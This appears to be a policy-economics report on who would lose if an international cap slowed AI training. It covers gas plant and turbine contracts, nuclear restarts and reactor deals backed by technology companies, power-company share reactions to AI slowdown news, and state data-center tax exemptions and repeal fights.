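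On-site gas plants depend even more on a single customer. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams committed about $1.6 billion to gas plants for one customer's data centers in Ohio under a ten-year contract, though such plants can last several decades. After a contract like this ends, a regulated utility could ask its other customers to pay for the plant's remaining years, but an on-site owner would need a new tenant or a grid connection to sell the power elsewhere. The owner would probably try to recover most of its money within the ten years, which makes the buyer's credit and minimum payments especially important. Owners of smaller, trailer-mounted turbines face less risk because they can move them to another site.

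Turbine makers have a longer list of buyers. A customer usually pays a non-refundable fee to reserve a place in the factory schedule, then makes larger payments after placing a firm order. In October 2025 GE Vernova, the largest American maker, reported 33 GW of gas turbines on order and 29 GW under reservation. At the production rate it planned for late 2026, about 20 GW a year, the firm orders would take less than two years to fill and the reservations about another year and a half. A cap would threaten the reservations first, because a customer that cancelled one would lose only its fee.

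If data center developers gave up their places in the turbine queue, GE Vernova could offer them to utilities replacing coal plants or to buyers abroad. But some utilities are in the queue because of AI. Entergy Louisiana's approved and proposed plants for Meta total about 7.5 GW, and Georgia Power's new gas capacity is also largely for data centers. An international cap could therefore remove far more orders than the technology companies had placed themselves. GE Vernova would still have its firm orders and maintenance income from turbines already running, but firm orders on the 2025 scale would keep its factories busy for less than two years. After that, some of the factory space it had added for expected growth could sit unused.

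Gas producers have the least at stake. An efficient 1 GW plant running nonstop burns about 0.16 billion cubic feet a day, while American wells produce more than 100 billion. Ten such plants would use about 1.5 percent of production. If data centers no longer needed that gas, export terminals, factories, homes and other power plants could buy it, though perhaps at a lower price. The owner of a pipeline built to one campus has no other customers, so it depends on the customer's promise to pay for space in the pipe whether or not the customer uses the gas.

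## Nuclear restarts and new reactors backed by technology companies

Nuclear developers depend on their customers even more than the owners of on-site gas plants do. Technology companies will be the main buyers of electricity from two of the three closed American reactors due to restart. They have also signed agreements for about 9.5 GW of new reactors, but most of these agreements do not yet oblige them to buy electricity.

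### The three restarts

| | Crane, Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa | Palisades, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Constellation | NextEra Energy | Holtec International |
| Capacity | 835 MW | 615 MW | 805 MW |
| Closed | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Buyer | Microsoft, all output | Google, over 90%; an Iowa cooperative, about 50 MW | Two electric cooperatives, all output |
| Contract | 20 years | 25 years with Google | Deliveries due by March 1, 2027 |
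| Federal loan or guarantee | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion | Up to $1.52 billion |
| Cost | $1.6 billion | Google's share undisclosed | Up to $1 billion in a 2022 estimate |
| Target | 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2027 |
| Status in late 2026 | Environmental review complete | Licensing decisions due by January 2028 | Fuel loaded, tests remaining |

Holtec has contracted to sell all of Palisades' output to two rural cooperatives, Wolverine Power and Hoosier Energy, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* presents Palisades as power for AI, along with Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) and Duane Arnold. That description fits only Crane and most of Duane Arnold. Including the 50 MW that an Iowa cooperative will buy from Duane Arnold, cooperatives will buy about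 38 percent of the three plants' combined output.

The plan to restart Palisades is also older than the AI boom. The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?* reports that Jigar Shah, who ran the Department of Energy's loan office, emailed Holtec's chief executive in March 2022 about the subsidies a restart might receive. That was eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In addition to the federal loan guarantee, public support included $1.3 billion from the Department of Agriculture for the two cooperatives and $300 million from Michigan for Holtec.

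Palisades is closest to operating, but it missed Holtec's original target of generating power in the fall of 2025. Inspections found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and in September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped over inside the reactor (Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026)). In late October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant might restart by the end of November (WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026)). On November 30, Holtec announced only that the reactor was fully loaded and in cold shutdown, with testing still ahead (World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026)).

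Constellation hopes to have Crane running before the end of 2027 (Acharya 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*). Earlier projections were as late as 2031. In June FERC let the company transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from another of its plants (World Nuclear News 2026, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, finished its environmental review in September (World Nuclear News 2026, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*), but Constellation also needs the NRC's permission to load fuel.

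Duane Arnold would be the most exposed of the three if governments agreed to a cap soon. The NRC's decisions could come as late as January 2028, about a year before the planned restart, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026), so NextEra could still avoid some of the spending if Google lost interest in 2027. Google paid for the early licensing work, but the companies have not published what Google would owe if it withdrew.

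Microsoft would have other uses for Crane's power if a cap stopped some of its training. According to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*, the company needs electricity for data centers in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Chicago and northern Virginia, and large training runs probably use only a few percent of AI computing.

### Purchases, prepayments and options

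The agreements for new reactors commit technology companies to much less than the announced capacity suggests.

| Companies | Announced capacity | Technology company's commitment | Earliest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos Power | 500 MW | Framework for later purchase contracts | 2030 |
| Amazon and X-energy | More than 5,000 MW | Investment in X-energy, development funding for 320 MW, options on the rest | Early 2030s |
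| Meta and Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW | Arrangement to prepay for power | About 2030 |
| Meta and TerraPower | About 2,800 MW | Funding for two reactors, rights to energy from up to six more | 2032 |

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has made the most definite purchase agreement in the Google and Kairos plan. In 2025 it agreed to buy up to 50 MW from Hermes 2, a Kairos reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Google receives the clean-energy credits. The other 450 MW in the plan would need further contracts.

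Amazon has more options than obligations. It paid for two years of work to reduce the risks of the first project, which Energy Northwest, a public power agency in Washington State, is developing. Amazon would have the right to buy power from the first four reactors. Energy Northwest's Greg Cullen told S&P Global that the work was meant to produce a term sheet for a future power purchase agreement. That agreement was also supposed to help Energy Northwest get a government loan (Energy Intelligence's *Newbuild*).

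X-energy said in its 2026 prospectus that it had more than 11 GW of potential orders, "assuming each customer exercises its contingent rights in full." It also said that it had never delivered a commercial reactor and that no customer had made a final investment decision to build one. X-energy has a letter of intent with Talen to study reactors in the PJM region, but the letter doesn't commit either company to build any.

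Meta's arrangement with Oklo could put money into a project earlier than an option would. Oklo plans to spend Meta's prepayments on nuclear fuel and the first phase of a campus in Pike County, Ohio (Oklo). If a cap led Meta to abandon the campus, Oklo might already have spent the money and would need another buyer for the electricity. Meta has also agreed to support two 345 MW TerraPower reactors. The companies had not named any sites when they announced the deal in January 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Meta strikes deals with Vistra, Oklo, TerraPower*.

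Of the projects in the table, which total 9.5 GW, only Hermes 2 appears to have a construction permit. It accounts for 50 MW, about half a percent of the total, and the NRC issued its permit in 2024 for an earlier, smaller design. X-energy expects its first permit in early 2027, but for a reactor at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. Oklo has a reactor running in Texas, but it is a test unit that the Department of Energy authorized, and new commercial designs need NRC approval (The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*).

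### Why an early reactor needs its buyer

The last two large reactors built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $16 billion each and opened seven years late, according to X-energy. Each has a capacity of about 1,100 MW, so the cost was roughly $14,500 per kilowatt. Waterford 5, one of Entergy's gas plants for Meta, will cost about $2,330 per kilowatt, including overruns, and restarting Crane will cost about $1,900 per kilowatt.

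The longer a plant takes to build, the more interest builds up before it earns anything. With even spending and 8 percent annual interest, financing adds about 22 percent to the cost of a plant built over five years, compared with 8 percent for one built over two. A gas plant's owner can also stop buying fuel if its customer leaves, whereas most of a reactor's lifetime cost is construction.

Suppose a developer builds four of X-energy's reactors, 320 MW in total, for $10,000 per kilowatt including construction interest. That comes to $3.2 billion, which the owner repays over 30 years at 8 percent, or $284 million a year. The plant runs 95 percent of the time, as X-energy expects, and costs another $30 per megawatt-hour to fuel and operate:

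yearly output = 320 MW × 8,760 hours × 95% = 2.66 million megawatt-hours

cost per megawatt-hour = $284 million ÷ 2.66 million + $30 = $137

yearly premium = 2.66 million × (cost − market price)

| Case | Reactor's cost per MWh | Market price per MWh | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plant | $137 | $60 | $204 million |
| Market price falls | $137 | $45 | $244 million |
| Later plant, 30% cheaper to build | $105 | $60 | $119 million |

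The costs and prices assumed here are illustrative, and actual ones may be higher or lower. In the first case, the buyer would pay $4.1 billion above the market price over 20 years. A hyperscaler might pay that premium to get reliable, low-carbon power and help start a new industry. If a utility with 300,000 household customers paid the same premium, it would have to charge each household an extra $680 a year.

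X-energy says the Department of Energy and industry experts think repeated construction could achieve the 30 percent saving. Vogtle's second new unit was reportedly about 20 percent cheaper than its first. But these savings require someone to order the first few plants at the high price. A training cap could make a technology company less willing to do so, and could also lower the market price, which would widen the premium.

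Once a reactor is running, it depends less on its buyer. If it cost $30 per megawatt-hour to operate and the market price were $45, the owner would have a reason to keep it open, even though investors might never recover their money. A cap agreed in the next two years would therefore threaten far more new reactors than one agreed in the late 2030s, although the later cap could leave somebody with a larger loss.

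### Who else would buy the power

Palisades is the best evidence that ordinary customers would buy a restarted plant's output, but they are buying it with a large subsidy. If the cooperatives used all $1.3 billion for Palisades, the subsidy would be worth about $10 per megawatt-hour over 20 years of output.

However, all three plants originally closed because they cost too much to run, Tom's Hardware reports. Duane Arnold's owner had planned to close it after Alliant Energy, an Iowa utility, chose not to renew its contract, and a windstorm in August 2020 ended operations sooner (Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026)). Alliant might decide differently now that demand is growing. But much of that growth comes from data centers, so a slowdown that led Google to withdraw could also lower the price Alliant would pay.

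Crane could also bring in capacity payments. If Constellation keeps them and can sell 760 MW into PJM's capacity market, it would earn about $90 million a year at the $325 ceiling. Repaying the $1.6 billion restart cost over 30 years at 8 percent would take about $142 million a year. Capacity payments would cover most of that repayment, but not the plant's operating costs as well. Even this assumes that a cap does not push the capacity price far below its ceiling.

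Some new reactors have potential customers besides technology companies. Dow wants steam as well as electricity from X-energy's first plant. The British energy company Centrica hopes to build about 6 GW of X-energy's reactors under a non-binding agreement. In Washington, Energy Northwest could add eight reactors and offer their power to local utilities as well as Amazon, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon updates SMR progress, with new images of proposed plant*. None of these customers has agreed to pay the premium on Amazon's first four reactors.

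Politicians often support nuclear power for reasons that would still apply if AI slowed down. Energy Secretary Wright has argued that the grid must be able to meet peak demand, or hospitals will close and people will die, according to Fox Business' *Energy secretary says grid must be built for ‘peak demand’*. Holtec International's *Palisades’ Methodical March Toward Restart Reaches a Major Milestone* (2026) reports that Bill Huizenga, the Republican who represents the Palisades area in Congress, praised the plant's contribution to reliability and jobs when he visited. The Trump administration wants American nuclear capacity to reach 400 GW by 2050, about four times today's level.

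If a technology company withdrew, governments could subsidize the plant instead, as they have at Palisades from the start. That seems plausible for a nearly finished restart. Subsidizing 9.5 GW of new reactors at the premium in the example would cost about $6 billion a year, or $3.5 billion if all of them were 30 percent cheaper to build. Congress would probably support a few of these plants rather than pay that much for all of them.

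### Reactor towns, federal lenders and unions

Google wants to build a data center next to the Duane Arnold reactor near Palo, Iowa, and the two projects have drawn different local reactions. Former plant workers have spoken in favor of the restart at public meetings, but Palo residents have protested against the data center, and the dispute has strained relations between the city and Linn County. Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly promised 450 permanent jobs, more than $70 million in taxes and $40 million for schools. The reactor would bring those benefits regardless of who bought its power, but NextEra might not reopen it without Google's contract.

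Some residents near Palisades objected to Holtec's method of removing the tipped fuel assembly, which they considered untested and unsafe. In Pike County, Oklo bought its site with help from a nonprofit that finds new uses for former Department of Energy land. Oklo expects thousands of construction and operating jobs over several years, but only 40 to 50 more permanent jobs for every eight reactors it adds (Oklo 2026). County officials who want those jobs would have a reason to defend Meta's buildout, because Meta is the campus's only announced customer.

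The federal government has become a large creditor of the restarts, with loans and guarantees of up to $4.4 billion. Of that, $2.9 billion is for Crane and Duane Arnold and so depends heavily on payments from Microsoft and Google. In October the Department of Energy also offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion to increase the output of existing reactors. Google's and Amazon's contracts support almost all of the added 1.1 GW, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates*. Constellation has not committed to every project, so a cap could still lead it to drop some before the government lends the money.

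As a lender, the department has a reason to want technology companies to keep their promises. But it supported the Palisades restart, which had no AI buyer, under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Its officials could warn a president that a cap would endanger nuclear loans, but they could not block the agreement. A president who wanted both a cap and more reactors could support the plants in other ways.

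Nuclear unions also have mixed interests. Workers who run the plants need a working reactor and have little reason to care whether Microsoft or a cooperative buys its output. Construction unions gain from restarts too, and their Pennsylvania council commissioned a 2024 study of Crane's economic benefits. Both groups would probably fight a cap that threatened a specific plant, but a guaranteed replacement buyer could satisfy the workers who run it. Construction workers would still lose work on the data centers that Microsoft and Google no longer needed to build.

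## How power company shares reacted to signs of an AI slowdown

If news makes an AI slowdown more likely, the fall in a power company's share price roughly measures what its shareholders expect to lose. Three recent shocks provide such evidence: a cheap Chinese AI model in January 2025, Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026, and the elections that November.

### Separating the news from the market

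A share can fall simply because the whole market fell that day. Economists use an **event study** to remove that part of the movement:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

A share's return here is the percentage change in its price over the day. Its beta is the percentage it usually moves when the market moves 1 percent, which researchers estimate from prices in the months before the news. Regulated utilities usually have a beta below 1 because people pay their electricity bills even when the economy is weak.

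On September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, shares in the turbine maker GE Vernova fell 8.6 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.5 percent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Did GE Vernova Stock Fall Today* (2026). With a beta of 1, the calculation is:

−8.6% − (1 × −0.5%) = −8.1%

With a beta of 2, the result would be −7.6 percent, so the choice of beta makes little difference on a day when the market barely moved. It made a large difference on November 5, when the S&P 500 fell almost 4.4 percent. An investor would have expected a share with a beta of 1 to fall by the same amount and a share with a beta of 0.5 to fall by 2.2 percent.

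An abnormal return also has to be large compared with the share's ordinary swings, and GE Vernova's swings are wide. The shares fell 6 percent on the morning of November 10 as investors reversed the previous day's rally, according to *GE Vernova Declines 6% as AI Power Stocks Give Back Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026). A fall of 8.1 percent is large even for this company, but not so large that only the essay could explain it.

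The abnormal return also combines two things that investors have to guess:

fall in share price = rise in the chance of a slowdown × loss of value if it happens

The 8.1 percent fall in GE Vernova's share price cannot by itself show how much value investors thought the company would lose in a slowdown, because that depends on how much more likely they thought the essay made one. An increase of 20 percentage points implies a loss of about 40 percent, while an increase of 40 points implies a loss of about 20 percent.

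Subtracting the market's movement can also remove part of the reaction to AI news, because AI companies make up so much of the American stock market that bad news about AI lowers the index itself. On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia fell almost 17 percent and caused a sizeable part of the market's loss (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*).

### January 2025: a model that needed less computing

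DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, caused that drop with R1, a model that roughly matched leading American ones but reportedly cost much less to train. If developers could build good models with fewer chips, they might also need fewer power plants. Vistra's shares fell more than 28 percent on January 27, GE Vernova's 21.5 percent and Constellation's 20.8 percent. Vistra lost $18.4 billion in market value and Constellation $22.8 billion, according to Energy Connects' *DeepSeek’s Promise of Energy Efficiency Darkens Power Stocks* (2025).

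Shares in developers of new reactors fell about as far. Good (2025) reports that Oklo lost 25.6 percent and its competitor NuScale 27.5 percent. Neither company was selling power from a commercial reactor, so their value depended almost entirely on future customers.

Power producers probably kept some of the gains that data centers had brought them, although analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI wrote that the fall had in effect wiped those gains out. After the fall, Vistra's shares still traded at 46 times annual earnings and Constellation's at 31 times, compared with just under 24 for the S&P 500's utilities as a group. Vistra's and Talen's shares were also still worth more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. Investors still expected demand from AI, though they had become less optimistic about it.

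JPMorgan's Jeremy Tonet thought the market had overreacted, because cheaper AI would lead more people to use it. The largest technology companies have since kept increasing their investment, which supports his view. The shares began to recover the next day, though slowly at first. Yahoo Finance's *AI power stocks attempt rebound as DeepSeek release casts 'uncertainty' over industry* reported that Vistra was up a little over 4 percent during trading, a gain that would have recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

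Efficiency gains like DeepSeek's reduce the power needed to train and run models, whereas a cap on large training runs would directly affect only a few percent of AI computing. But these gains also make AI cheaper, and the resulting growth in use can offset the power savings. A cap would not make models more efficient, so Tonet's reason for buying the shares would be weaker, although developers might cut prices to fill the chips they could no longer use for training.

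### September 2026: a call to slow down

The September 14 fall is the closest of the three to a reaction to a cap on computing, because investors were responding to the idea that AI companies would deliberately slow model development. But Amodei had not asked for such a cap, and Trump rejected a slowdown within days. An agreement between the United States and China would be far more credible than an essay, so GE Vernova's shares might fall much further in response.

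GE Vernova makes turbines, so its fall is weak evidence of how a cap would affect companies that sell electricity. Its shares could be unusually sensitive because customers can give up a turbine reservation more easily than a long power contract.

Three weeks later, investors were optimistic about power producers again. On October 6 Constellation's shares surged after it agreed to expand its reactors' output for Google. Vistra's rose sharply after the Department of Energy confirmed a conditional loan commitment of up to $4.2 billion, according to Dow Jones' *Utilities Up After Constellation, Google Deal* (2026). The utilities sector was still well down for the year, partly because interest rates had risen. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for companies that build power plants and utilities' dividends less attractive relative to government bonds.

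### November 2026: a vote on data centers

On November 4, the day after the elections, Vistra fell by as much as 16 percent and GE Vernova by as much as 12 percent during trading, the Peruvian newspaper Gestión reported. They closed down about 15 and 10 percent, according to *‘Seismic’ blue wave triggers the sinking of oil prices, energy stocks* (Blum, 2026). Closing prices are the better measure because prices can swing widely during the day. The solar company First Solar was up 18.2 percent at one point that day, according to Reuters' *Les valeurs du secteur de l'IA reculent*, but closed up just over 4 percent, according to Blum.

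Investors worried mainly about Texas, where Citigroup's analysts had expected up to 40 percent of American data centers to go. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had proposed a moratorium on new data center permits. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, a Jefferies analyst, called the election result a "Texas shock."

The share prices fit that explanation. NRG Energy, which like Vistra is building gas plants in Texas, fell less than half as far as Vistra in January 2025 but four-fifths as far on November 4. Constellation, whose reactors are mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, was down 7.7 percent during trading when Vistra was down 14 percent. Nvidia lost only about 3 percent, according to Heatmap's *Wall Street’s Winners and Losers From the Blue Tsunami* (2026). It can sell its chips to data centers in any state, while a power plant cannot follow its customers to another state. An international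 training cap would apply everywhere, so the pattern of losses would probably be closer to January's.

A permit pause and a training cap would also spare different projects. Analysts at William Blair pointed out that Hinojosa's pause would not apply to projects already under construction, so owners of existing plants might gain by facing fewer new competitors for power customers. A training cap could affect a finished data center, but it would not prevent anyone from building one to serve customers.

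Other news makes the November figures hard to interpret. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, so investors moved money between whole industries. Reuters' *AI data center stocks dip, renewables surge after Democrat sweep* (2026) reports that hospital shares rose and defense shares fell, and that analysts doubted any law would seriously slow data center construction. Oil prices fell 8 percent the same day on hopes of peace with Iran. Liberty Energy and ProPetro, which supply gas generators, lost at least 10 percent, but both also serve oil drillers, so the fall in oil prices could explain part of their losses. The two largest gas producers, EQT and Expand Energy, lost at most 5 percent, even though gas prices rose. Their smaller losses fit with gas producers having many buyers besides data centers.

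### Why producers fell and most regulated utilities did not

The table subtracts the S&P 500's return from each company's, which assumes a beta of 1. The index fell 1.5 percent on January 27, 2025, and rose about 1.6 percent on November 4, 2026. The adjusted figures are in percentage points, and most are rounded because Blum gives whole numbers.

| Company | January 27, 2025 | Minus the market | November 4, 2026 | Minus the market |
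|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Over −28% | −27 | −15% | −17 |
| GE Vernova | −21.5% | −20 | −10% | −12 |
| NRG Energy | −13.2% | −12 | −12% | −14 |
| Duke Energy | Rose | Above +1.5 | +3% | +1 |

Southern and American Electric Power also rose on January 27. The market fell much further on November 5, 2026, when the S&P 500 lost almost 4.4 percent. Meyer reports in *The Anti-Utility Election* that Duke and Southern rose that day, and that a utilities index fell less than 1 percent. This surprised him, because many of the winning candidates had promised to be tougher on utilities. If both stocks had a beta of 0.5, their abnormal returns would have been above 2.2 percent.

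These differences suggest that investors expected shareholders of independent producers to bear most of the loss if AI demand disappointed, and shareholders of regulated utilities to bear little. That expectation is reasonable because regulated utilities can usually recover past spending from their customers.

Companies between the two extremes strengthen the argument. Public Service Enterprise Group, which owns both a regulated New Jersey utility and nuclear plants that sell at market prices, fell 6.8 percent on January 27. Entergy, a regulated company, fell 4.5 percent. It had announced its gas plants for Meta, but Louisiana's commission did not approve them until seven months later. Entergy's owners could lose an unusually large source of growth, so its fall is consistent with the theory.

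The gap has at least two other possible explanations. Producers' shares had risen much more on hopes for AI, with Constellation's more than doubling in a year, so they had further to fall. Investors also tend to buy shares in steady companies when they are selling risky ones. By Hansen and Alpert's figures, large companies with low share prices relative to their earnings gained 1.7 percent on average on January 27, and few of them had anything to do with electricity. Duke's rise may have been part of the same shift.

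Share prices also can't show who would pay instead of shareholders. If Duke's shareholders are safe because its other customers would cover the cost of an idle plant, those customers have a stake in AI demand.

### What executives told investors

Vistra's chief executive, James Burke, tried to calm investors on an earnings call on November 6. He argued that the elections had brought clarity after months of political uncertainty and could help projects move forward. Sahay reports in *Le producteur d'électricité Vistra affirme n'avoir constaté aucun transfert de la demande* that Vistra said demand from hyperscalers was still strong and had not moved from Texas to the PJM region. The shares were up 10.2 percent that afternoon. That gain would have recovered more than half of the November 4 loss if the shares had closed unchanged on November 5.

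Vistra's earnings also gave investors a reason to buy. The company reported an adjusted quarterly profit of $2.38 billion, when analysts had expected about $2.1 billion. An event study of November 6 could not separate the effect of the earnings from that of Burke's argument. Burke also had an obvious reason to sound confident, and "clarity" overstated what was known, since the new governor had not taken office and observers disagreed about what she intended. A Houston financial adviser told Dow Jones' *Utilities Down as Treasury Yields Rise* (2026) that Hinojosa had not mentioned a moratorium, which contradicts Gestión's account.

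Burke said that "load interconnect queues were overstated across the country," especially in ERCOT, the main Texas grid, and blamed speculative developers, according to Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. His claim matches what happened in Ohio when AEP asked developers to pay for studies and sign contracts. It also suits Vistra, because if many of the proposed data centers were never real, losing them costs the company nothing.

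The recovery was uneven. Power shares rallied on November 9 after Constellation reported its earnings, then fell the next day. Dow Jones' *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) reports that Constellation lost more than 3.5 percent on November 17 as investors waited for Nvidia's results and Anthropic's first day on the stock market. Because prices swing like this, a one-day loss is a poor forecast of the permanent damage from a cap.

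Share price reactions are an even poorer forecast of political opposition. A shareholder who fears a cap can sell within seconds, which is much easier than organizing against it, and the buyer pays a price that already reflects the risk. Executives have more reason to act, since they are often paid partly in shares and cannot leave as easily. After the November elections, though, utility executives mostly changed what they told investors. *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that they shifted from promoting their lists of planned data centers to emphasizing other sources of growth, their concern about customers' bills and their good relations with incoming officials. They would find it harder to tell Congress that a cap would ruin them after telling investors that their growth does not depend on data centers.

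## Tax exemptions and incentives from states and foreign hosts

State governments also have a stake in the buildout, mostly through taxes they have agreed not to collect. Forty states subsidize data centers, usually by exempting them from sales tax, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026).

### What the exemption is worth

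A company that buys servers in Virginia normally pays sales tax on them. A data center with an exemption certificate pays none on its servers, cooling systems, generators or batteries, though it still pays on ordinary building improvements such as roofing. The rates appear in JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission. The state charges 4.3 percent, local governments 1 percent, and some regions at least another 0.7 percent. At the lowest of those regional rates, the tax forgone on $1 billion of equipment is:

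$1 billion × (4.3% + 1% + 0.7%) = $60 million

The state's own share is $43 million.

Operators typically replace their computers every five years, and the exemption covers the replacements. A site that spent $1 billion each time would avoid $240 million over 20 years if the exemption lasted that long. The Wisconsin legislature's budget office expects four planned projects to cost the state $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million a year afterward. AutoInformed cites this estimate from a 2026 report by Good Jobs First, a research group critical of business subsidies.

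Virginia's data center operators bought $33.2 billion of equipment exempt from sales and use tax in fiscal year 2025, 53 percent more than the year before, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The operators supplied these figures, and the state did not check them.

| State | Tax forgone in 2025 | Projected for 2026 | What the figure covers |
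|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion | Not given | State, regional and local tax |
| Texas | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | State tax only |
| Georgia | Over $1 billion | $2.5 billion | State and local tax, two exemptions |

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the revenue lost to these exemptions. In 2023, Texas expected to forgo about $130 million in 2025, less than a seventh of the actual amount (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

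Good Jobs First adds up the revenue that states report losing to data center tax breaks. When a state publishes nothing, the group looks for figures in officials' statements and files public records requests. In 2025 it found that ten states were forgoing a combined total of about $3.1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). The true total was probably higher, since 14 states publish no comprehensive figure. But the method measures only the tax that companies avoided. A state that ended its exemption would collect less than that if some of the companies left.

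National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) rejects the word "subsidy" because states exempt most business equipment from sales tax anyway. That is a reasonable argument about sales tax design, but it fits Virginia's exemption less well. To qualify there, a company has to promise a minimum investment and a minimum number of jobs, as it would for any other incentive.

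### How many data centers would have come anyway

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using Virginia's sales tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. In 2024 it concluded that the exact effect was impossible to determine, but cited two kinds of evidence that the exemption matters. Companies called it essential in interviews, though they had an obvious reason to do so. Also, of the main American data center markets, only those in California and northern New Jersey charge sales tax on the equipment, and both are smaller than their locations would suggest.

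In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a study for Georgia's auditors, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that 70 percent of data center construction would have happened without the state's main data center tax exemption, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. The auditors put the forgone state tax at $474 million for the year. In January they corrected the report because it had overstated the economic benefits, according to WABE's *Revised audit reveals Georgia data centers’ economic impact massively overstated*.

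The choice between these estimates decides whether Virginia's exemption makes or loses money. Data centers there added 1,610 permanent jobs in fiscal 2025, so the state and its localities gave up $1.2 million for each one. If some of those jobs would have come anyway, the cost of each job the exemption caused is higher:

cost per job caused = tax forgone ÷ (new jobs × share that would not have come otherwise)

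The Department of Taxation also estimates that the 2025 investment will bring in $3.07 billion of other taxes over five years, $994 million of it for the state. Without the exemption, governments would collect both those taxes and the sales tax, but only from the projects that still came:

revenue without the exemption = share that would have come anyway × (other taxes + forgone sales tax)

| Share that would have come anyway | Forgone tax per job caused | Effect on state and local revenue | Effect on state revenue alone |
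|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Virginia's assumption) | $1.3 million | +$2.57 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| 50% | $2.4 million | +$0.56 billion | −$0.22 billion |
| 70% (Georgia's estimate) | $4.0 million | −$0.44 billion | −$0.70 billion |

The last column assumes that the state bears 74 percent of the forgone tax, its share in 2023. On these figures, state and local governments together recover the forgone tax if fewer than about 61 percent of projects would have come without the exemption. The limit for the state alone is about 41 percent, because two-thirds of the new revenue goes to localities. The department's revenue estimate is generous because it assumes that the exemption saved existing jobs as well as creating new ones, since an old data center might close if it could not replace its equipment cheaply.

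JLARC's results look better on jobs and worse on revenue. It credits the exemption with 84 jobs for every $1 million, or about $12,000 per job, because it counts jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the businesses where these workers spend their wages. But it finds that the state gets back only 48 cents for each dollar it forgoes, compared with an average of 41 cents for Virginia's incentives.

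Both states' estimates concern how exemptions affect which state a developer chooses. A project that Virginia loses may go to Ohio, so even if JLARC is right, ending every state's exemption at once might barely reduce American construction. A state could also lose far more from repealing its own exemption than from an equally severe international cap, which would restrict its competitors too.

### The repeal fights of 2026

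In 2026, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks, and eight states passed one, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found. Only Maine, which has few data centers, repealed all its data center tax breaks. Alabama shortened how long companies can claim its exemption, and Oregon suspended its subsidies for further study. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programs. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, acted after the program's annual cost rose from $555 million to $1.6 billion, but his pause covers only new applicants.

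The hardest fight was in Virginia, where Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship but disagreed among themselves. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, wanted to end the exemption, a move that would have raised about $1.6 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats said repeal would break the state's promise and damage its reputation with business, The Franklin News-Post reported. The dispute held up the budget for four months and threatened to cause the state's first government shutdown.

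The Data Center Coalition has cited JLARC's findings as proof that Virginia's sales tax exemption brings investment, jobs and tax revenue. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, objects that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on sales tax while a few data center companies avoid over a billion dollars of it.

The legislature kept the exemption and taxed data centers' electricity instead, in a budget that Spanberger signed on June 30. Data centers now pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). A data center drawing 100 MW around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. The industry would reach the $600 million limit at about 55 TWh a year, an average draw of 6.2 GW. E&E News' *Virginia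 Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* describes the tax as temporary and puts the value of the exemption at nearly $2 billion a year, so the tax takes less than a third of what the industry would have lost if Lucas had ended the exemption. Lucas says she will keep trying to end it.

In 2024 Georgia lawmakers voted to suspend the exemption despite heavy industry lobbying, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill as too abrupt, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A repeal might also have recovered little revenue. An analysis for the Georgia General Assembly estimates that 82.4 percent of the exempt purchases would also qualify for a second exemption, for large purchases of computer equipment, so lawmakers would have to end both to tax those purchases.

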